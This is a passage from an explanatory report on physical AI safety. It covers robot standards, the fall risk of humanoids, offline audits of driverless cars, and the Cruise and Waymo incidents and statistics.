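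These safeguards cover only some of the ways a robot can hurt people. A force limit that makes a bare gripper harmless does not make it safe with a knife, and a scanner may not stop an arm from pouring boiling water off the edge of a table. A robot that lifts a patient out of bed cannot keep its distance from the patient. In such cases, safety depends partly on the policy doing its task properly, so failure detectors matter more for preventing injuries.

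### Standards and law

The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which ISO revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the complete installation, including tools, fences and sensors. The revision added cybersecurity requirements and incorporated detailed guidance on sharing a workspace with people, which had been in a separate document. It describes applications, not robots, as "collaborative", because the same arm can be safe with a soft gripper and dangerous with a blade. ISO 13482 covers personal care robots.

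These standards are voluntary, but manufacturers use them to show that they meet the law. In the European Union, the Machinery Regulation is due to replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Under the regulation, an independent body must assess any machine-learning system with "self-evolving behaviour" that performs a safety function before it is sold. It is debatable whether that term covers a neural network that learns in the factory but no longer changes once sold. A manufacturer can avoid the assessment by using the learned policy only to move the boxes and conventional equipment for the protective stop.

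The regulation also requires control systems to keep autonomous machines with self-evolving behavior within a defined task and space. Manufacturers must make it possible to record data about safety-related decisions by software-based safety systems and to keep the data for a year. None of these rules requires a robot to write out its reasoning before it moves, but the AI requirements that the European Commission must add to the machinery rules by August 2028 could go further.

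### Robots that fall when they stop

A robot on two legs breaks the assumption that stopping is safe. It has to keep adjusting its joints to stay upright, so if a protective stop cuts the power, it falls. A stiff, evenly weighted body of height L that tips over from standing hits the floor with its top moving at

√(3gL)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a robot 1.7 meters tall, that is about 7 meters per second. A real humanoid would probably crumple instead of falling like a plank, but it could still seriously injure someone. The 1.35 meters that protected a person from the arm would leave them within reach of the fall.

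The robot could kneel or sit before switching off. If that took two seconds, the person would walk another 3.2 meters, so the robot would have to start much earlier. It also couldn't kneel if it was stopping because of an empty battery or a broken leg joint.

Alternatively, the robot could stop walking but keep its motors on and balance in place. Its motors, sensors and balance software would then be part of the safety system. In many humanoids, that software is a neural network trained by trial and error. To protect people, engineers would have to consider how the network works, because it would be keeping the robot from falling on someone.

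ISO is developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright, whether they have legs or wheels. A wide, heavy base on wheels avoids much of the problem because it stays upright without power. The simplest protection for a two-legged robot is to keep people farther away than it can fall, which works in a fenced part of a warehouse but not in a kitchen.

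## Driving: records, replay and review after the fact

Fences and protective stops prevent many accidents without anyone knowing why a robot moved as it did. After a crash or near miss, engineers do need to know why, and they have time to find out through an offline audit, a review of recorded behavior after the event. Investigators can spend six months studying a path that a driving model may have had 100 milliseconds to choose.

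An audit tries to answer three questions:

- What happened? Investigators need recordings from the car's sensors, a log of what the software detected and decided, any advice from remote staff, and accurate times for all of it.
- Why did it happen? They need the exact software, maps and settings the car was using, so that they can run the same scene again and change parts of it.
- How often does it happen? They need a fair sample of the situations in which it could have happened, including those in which nothing went wrong.

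A dramatic video may be enough to answer the first question, but it doesn't show whether the car makes the same mistake one time in ten or one time in a million.

### What the car records

Many cars already carry an event data recorder, which saves a few seconds of speed, braking and similar data around a crash. Under EU rules, the recorder continuously replaces old data in temporary storage with new data until a trigger, such as an airbag going off, makes it save what it has.

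A driverless car needs a fuller record. SAE's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), a recommended data format from an engineering association, points out that the driving system could be the only witness to a collision. TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, from a British transport research company, describes a data store that can confirm whether the system was in control, a fact that can decide who is legally liable in Britain. A trigger also starts a more detailed recording, so regulators can compare what the car did with what it should have done.

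The length of a recording limits what investigators can learn from it. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists a correction to draft UN rules that would require camera images from 7 seconds before a trigger to 7 seconds after it. Suppose a car passes a road-closure sign at 20 meters per second and hits a parked truck 30 seconds later. The sign is 600 meters behind the truck, but the images begin only 140 meters before the impact, so they show the collision but not the missed sign. If the car drives through the closure without touching anything, there may be no trigger and therefore no saved images. Companies can keep much longer logs, but outsiders then depend on what the companies choose to keep and hand over.

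### How much a clean sample proves

The formula for verifying a probe's false alarm rate also works for failures on the road, and it has a simpler approximate form. If reviewers check n independent cases and find no failures, they can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about

3 / n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 cases without a failure, reviewers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. If they find one failure, the 3 becomes 4.7.

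The formula only works for a fair sample. Three hundred passes of the same road closure on one night provide little more evidence than one pass. The search method matters too, because many reviewers would start by looking for hard braking and would miss a car that drives into a closed lane without braking hard.

### One audit from start to finish

In an invented case, a robotaxi turns onto a freeway ramp at two in the morning. A road crew has closed the ramp with cones, and the car brakes hard 4 meters short of a parked truck. Nobody is hurt. The audit might go like this:

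1. The hard braking makes the car save the last two minutes of sensor data, its decision log and its software version.
2. Engineers work out the sequence of events. The software detected the cones, but planned a path through a gap between two of them.
3. They feed the recorded data to the same version of the software 100 times. It chooses the gap in 92 runs, so the recording contains enough to reproduce the mistake.
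4. They change one thing at a time and repeat the runs.
5. They take a random sample of 1,800 closed ramps from the fleet's logs and find that cars entered 10 of them, or 1 in 180.
6. They retrain the model to treat a line of cones as a barrier even when the gaps are wide.
7. They run regression tests, which check that the new version still handles everything the old one did well.
8. They release the new version to a few cars, then to more.

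The altered replays in step 4 might give these results:

| Change to the scene | Runs in which the car enters the ramp (of 100) |
|---|---|
| None | 92 |
| Daylight instead of night | 90 |
| No parked van in front of the closure sign | 88 |
| Cones 5 meters apart instead of 12 | 6 |

The spacing of the cones clearly matters, and the darkness and the van hardly matter. The regression tests should include open ramps with cones along the shoulder, because a car that refused every ramp with a cone nearby would pass every test that used a closed ramp.

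The staged release is a slow way to confirm that the fix works. Suppose 45 of the company's 4,500 cars get the new version first, and each meets one closed ramp a week. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is now below 1 in 180, the company needs 540 closures without a failure, which would take those cars 12 weeks. The whole fleet would meet that many closures in less than a day, but a bad fix would then be in every car. Replays therefore have to provide most of the evidence before the release, and the first few cars mainly reveal problems that the simulator cannot reproduce.

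When the software takes a different path in a replay, the simulator has to generate the images because the real cameras recorded none from there. A recorded cyclist keeps riding as before, whatever the car does, unless engineers replace the cyclist with a simulated one that can react.

Replay can even hide a fault caused by a missed deadline. If the car's overloaded computer delivered a path 80 milliseconds late, a faster computer in a data center will deliver it on time. To reproduce the fault, engineers have to use the same hardware or add the recorded delays to the replay.

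### Asking for the reasons afterward

With no deadline, engineers could also use a large, slow model to generate an explanation from the recording of why the car took the ramp. Suppose it produces the plausible explanation that a parked van hid the closure sign. This is only a hypothesis, because the slow model played no part in the decision. The recording also shows how the drive ended, so the model may pick out whatever makes that ending look inevitable. The replays are evidence against this explanation, because the car still entered the ramp in 88 of 100 replays without the van.

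Asking the driving model itself has the same weakness, because it would write a new explanation from the recording. The experiments with edited text showed that even a sentence written before the action may have little connection to the path. The log at least preserves any sentence the model wrote at the time, while an answer produced a month later may change with the wording of the question.

These explanations are still useful for deciding what to test. A slow model could go through 10,000 logs, group similar incidents and suggest ten possible causes for each group. Engineers can reduce the effect of hindsight by ending the recording just before the mistake and asking the model what the car should do next. They would still need altered replays to find out which suggested cause is real.

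### What companies have to report

In the United States, companies must report certain crashes if an automated driving system was in use at the time or within the previous 30 seconds, so a crash still counts if the system switched off just before impact. NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, requires a report within five days if someone dies or goes to the hospital, if a car hits a pedestrian or another vulnerable road user, or if an airbag goes off. Reports of less severe crashes are due monthly. A notice from May 2026 describes a minimum amount of property damage for some of these crashes, and NHTSA presents the changes as a way to streamline reporting.

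The reports are less detailed than a car's own logs, and some have contained basic errors. NHTSA notes on its data page that companies sometimes classified driver-assistance systems, which need a person to supervise them, as automated driving systems, and vice versa. The order also covers only crashes, so the data leave out a car that drives through a work zone without hitting anything, although that near miss may be the best available warning. In July 2026 the US government was working on requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

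International rules go further. On June 24, 2026, a UN forum adopted a regulation for fully driverless systems, which Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) calls the first of its kind. Manufacturers must show that their system is at least as safe as a competent human driver. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds that they must have their safety management audited, keep monitoring and reporting how their cars perform, and equip the cars to store safety-relevant data.

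Regulation 185, the version of the rules that lets countries recognize each other's approvals, is not yet in force, although UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month. A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated July 30, gives countries six months to object. The regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object, so it will likely take effect at the end of January 2027. A parallel text covers countries that approve cars differently, such as the United States. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, explains that each country has to put that text into effect through its own rule-making.

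The UN rules rely more on a safety case than on pass-or-fail tests. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. For example, a company might claim that its car does not enter closed lanes, and support the claim with simulated closures and track tests. If a car then enters a closed lane, the company knows which claim is in doubt and has to revise the argument or the car. But the company writes the argument itself and may leave out a hazard it hasn't thought of.

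### Cruise and the missing part of the story

An audit also depends on the company telling investigators everything. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

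The car had recorded all of this. But three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of showing officials only the video up to the first stop. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate later concluded that staff had tried to play all of it, but that connection problems had probably kept officials from seeing it clearly. They also concluded that staff had not pointed out the dragging.

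Cruise also left the dragging out of its written report to NHTSA. In 2024 the company admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

Anyone who saw only the first part would have concluded that the car had reacted properly to a crash somebody else caused. The mistake was the attempt to pull over, and Cruise later recalled 950 cars to correct it. A regulator is better protected if it can obtain the original recordings, from well before the first impact until the car's final stop, than if it has to rely on a summary or a video call.

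### Waymo's average

Waymo publishes the largest comparison between driverless cars and people. Through June 2026, its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver and had 82% fewer crashes with a reported injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The table counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. The totals in the first two rows are calculated from the rates and percentages that Waymo reports.

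| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,023 | 182 |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 |
| Injury, between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Injury, one vehicle running into another from behind | 169 | 88 |

Waymo has an interest in the result, but the crash counts come from legally required reports, and the company publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation. Many human crashes never reach the police, so Waymo raises the human figure, using an estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that adjustment, the human figure would be about 696 injury crashes, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

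The human figure in this comparison includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the comparison does not show that Waymo is safer than the competent driver in the UN rules. It also leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven too few miles to compare.

### The closed lanes

On May 18, 2026, Waymo cars drove into active construction zones on freeways. The company took corrective action and, in June, recalled more than 3,800 cars. *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* (Dent, 2026) described the cause as a software issue. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reported that cars had driven past ramp-closure signs.

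The problem returned in the autumn, with eight incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Another car tried to get past police who were holding back traffic and briefly drove onto the shoulder. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reported that the state's freeway ban took effect on November 11. The DMV had found an "imminent hazard to public safety". KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reported that the ban will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem.

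Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every market, its second such halt of the year in California (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the company announced two recalls on November 20, one for closed freeway lanes and one for situations in which a person directs traffic by hand. Each covers 4,488 cars. Waymo can make such recalls without bringing cars into a workshop, because it can change the software remotely. Its remedy for the closed-lane problem, for now, is to keep the cars off freeways. According to Rivers, one of the two problems still had no fix at the end of November.

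None of this contradicts the 82% figure. The May and autumn incidents happened on freeways, which the comparison leaves out. The autumn incidents also happened after the comparison's data end in June, and they caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not have counted as injury crashes.

Even a fault that did injure people could disappear in the average. Suppose one mile in 10,000 runs through a road closure, where a car has 100 injury crashes per million miles, while everywhere else it has Waymo's 0.67. The overall rate is then

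0.9999 × 0.67 + 0.0001 × 100 = 0.68

In this example, miles driven through closures are about 150 times as dangerous as other miles, but they raise the average risk by less than 2%, and the car still has 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. People who work in the closures bear most of that danger, while everybody else on the road gets the benefit, so a regulator has good reason to act on a specific fault even when the average is excellent.

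The public reports do not establish why the June remedy failed. Engineers may have fixed one kind of closure and missed others, or a later update may have brought the old fault back. Replaying the May recordings on the November software would help distinguish these explanations. If the cars entered the same work zones again, the remedy had failed or an update had undone it. If they stayed out, the autumn closures probably differed in a way the tests had not covered.

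### Rare deaths and new software

There are roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads. By the 3 / n formula, a fleet would have to drive 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower. Waymo has driven slightly more than that, but its cars have been involved in fatal crashes. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco ran into a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. With one death in the count, the fleet would need about 395 million miles. The national rate also includes freeways and country roads, so it is only a rough standard for a fleet in cities. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has driven too few miles for a statistically meaningful one.

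Software updates make the problem harder. If a fleet drives 5 million miles a week and gets new software every six weeks, each version drives 30 million miles. If nobody dies in that time, the company can be confident only that the version causes fewer than 10 deaths per 100 million miles, which is about eight times the national rate.

Injury crashes are common enough to give some evidence about the safety of each software version. At Waymo's average rate, there would be about 20 in 30 million miles, compared with 113 for human drivers. The company would notice if a new version had 40 over that distance, but if it had 24, nobody could tell whether the software had become slightly worse or the cars had been unlucky.

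Waymo pools the miles driven by all versions of its software. This is reasonable if each version drives much like the last, but a strict critic could object that any change to the code means starting again, as Mobileye's researchers did about testing in general. A company can partly answer this objection by replaying the same random sample of recorded scenes with the old and new versions. If the two versions choose practically the same path in 99.9% of the scenes, the old record is still good evidence about scenes like those, and engineers can examine the remaining 0.1% one by one. The comparison is more informative after a change to a single rule than after retraining a whole network, which can alter the car's behavior in rare situations that the sample doesn't contain.

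### Whether learning after the harm is good enough

Audits come too late for the person who was hurt, but their defenders reply that a fleet improves faster than people do. Engineers who correct how a driving model reads a line of cones can improve thousands of cars overnight, whereas a human driver who learns from the same mistake improves only their own driving.

The strength of this reply depends on how many people get hurt before the correction arrives. In the invented audit, 4,500 cars each met one closed ramp a week and entered 1 in 180, or 25 a week. If one entry in 50 injured somebody, there would be an injury every two weeks on average, and a fix that took eight weeks would come after about four injuries. Keeping the cars off freeways from the first day would prevent nearly all of these injuries. A company should therefore restrict the cars first and look for the cause afterward,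 even though it loses business in the meantime.

Cars in a fleet also share faults, so when one misreads widely spaced cones, thousands of others could make the same mistake, whereas human drivers differ from one another. The correction also has to work, and Waymo's first one for closed freeways lasted less than six months. Other companies may not benefit at all, because they don't see Waymo's logs and the federal crash data leaves out incidents without a crash.

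Still, California acted on Waymo's eleven closed-lane incidents from the autumn before anyone was hurt. Audits work much better against faults that first cause harmless incidents than against faults that kill someone the first time they appear.

Engineers can also study crashes between human drivers. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own software in place of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the driver who had to respond. But crashes caused by people are a poor guide to mistakes that software might make and people rarely do, such as steering through a gap in a line of cones.
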